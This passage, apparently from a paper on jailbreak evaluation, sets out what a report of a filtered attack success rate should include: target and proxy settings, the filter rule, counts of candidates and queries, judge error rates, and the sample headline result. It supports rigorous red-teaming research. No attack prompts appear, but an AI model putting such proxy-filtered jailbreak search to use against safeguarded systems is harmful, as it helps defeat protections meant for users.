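To make a filtered ASR interpretable, a report should give:

- the versions and settings of the target and the proxy, including system prompts, sampling settings, compression and any external safeguards
- the filter's rule, and whether candidates compete within each goal or across all goals
- the numbers of candidates generated, passed and tried, the number of successes, and the number of goals for which nothing reached the target
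- the number of tries per prompt and per goal, the rule for combining them into an ASR, and how often saved successes worked again
- the number of calls to the proxy and to the target, counted separately
- the number of rejects tried on the target, how the tester chose them, and how many worked
- the judge, with its error rate on each target
- the source of the harmful goals, and any check that answering them would really be harmful
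- whether the search adapted to the target and its safeguards

Current practice falls short of this list. Chao and colleagues gave no query counts for transferred attacks because it was unclear how to count them. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define ASR ambiguously, and that researchers usually can't correct a bad comparison afterwards unless they kept very detailed records. JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues' benchmark, stores the prompt, response, number of queries and verdict for each attack. A filtered test should also store the proxy's score and the filter's decision for every candidate, including those it rejected.

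The headline result can still be short. For the worked example, it might read: "We found jailbreaks for at least 24 of 50 goals. The filter passed 200 of 1,000 candidates. We tried each of these once, and 60 succeeded. We also tried 60 randomly chosen rejects, and three succeeded, all on goals already counted."
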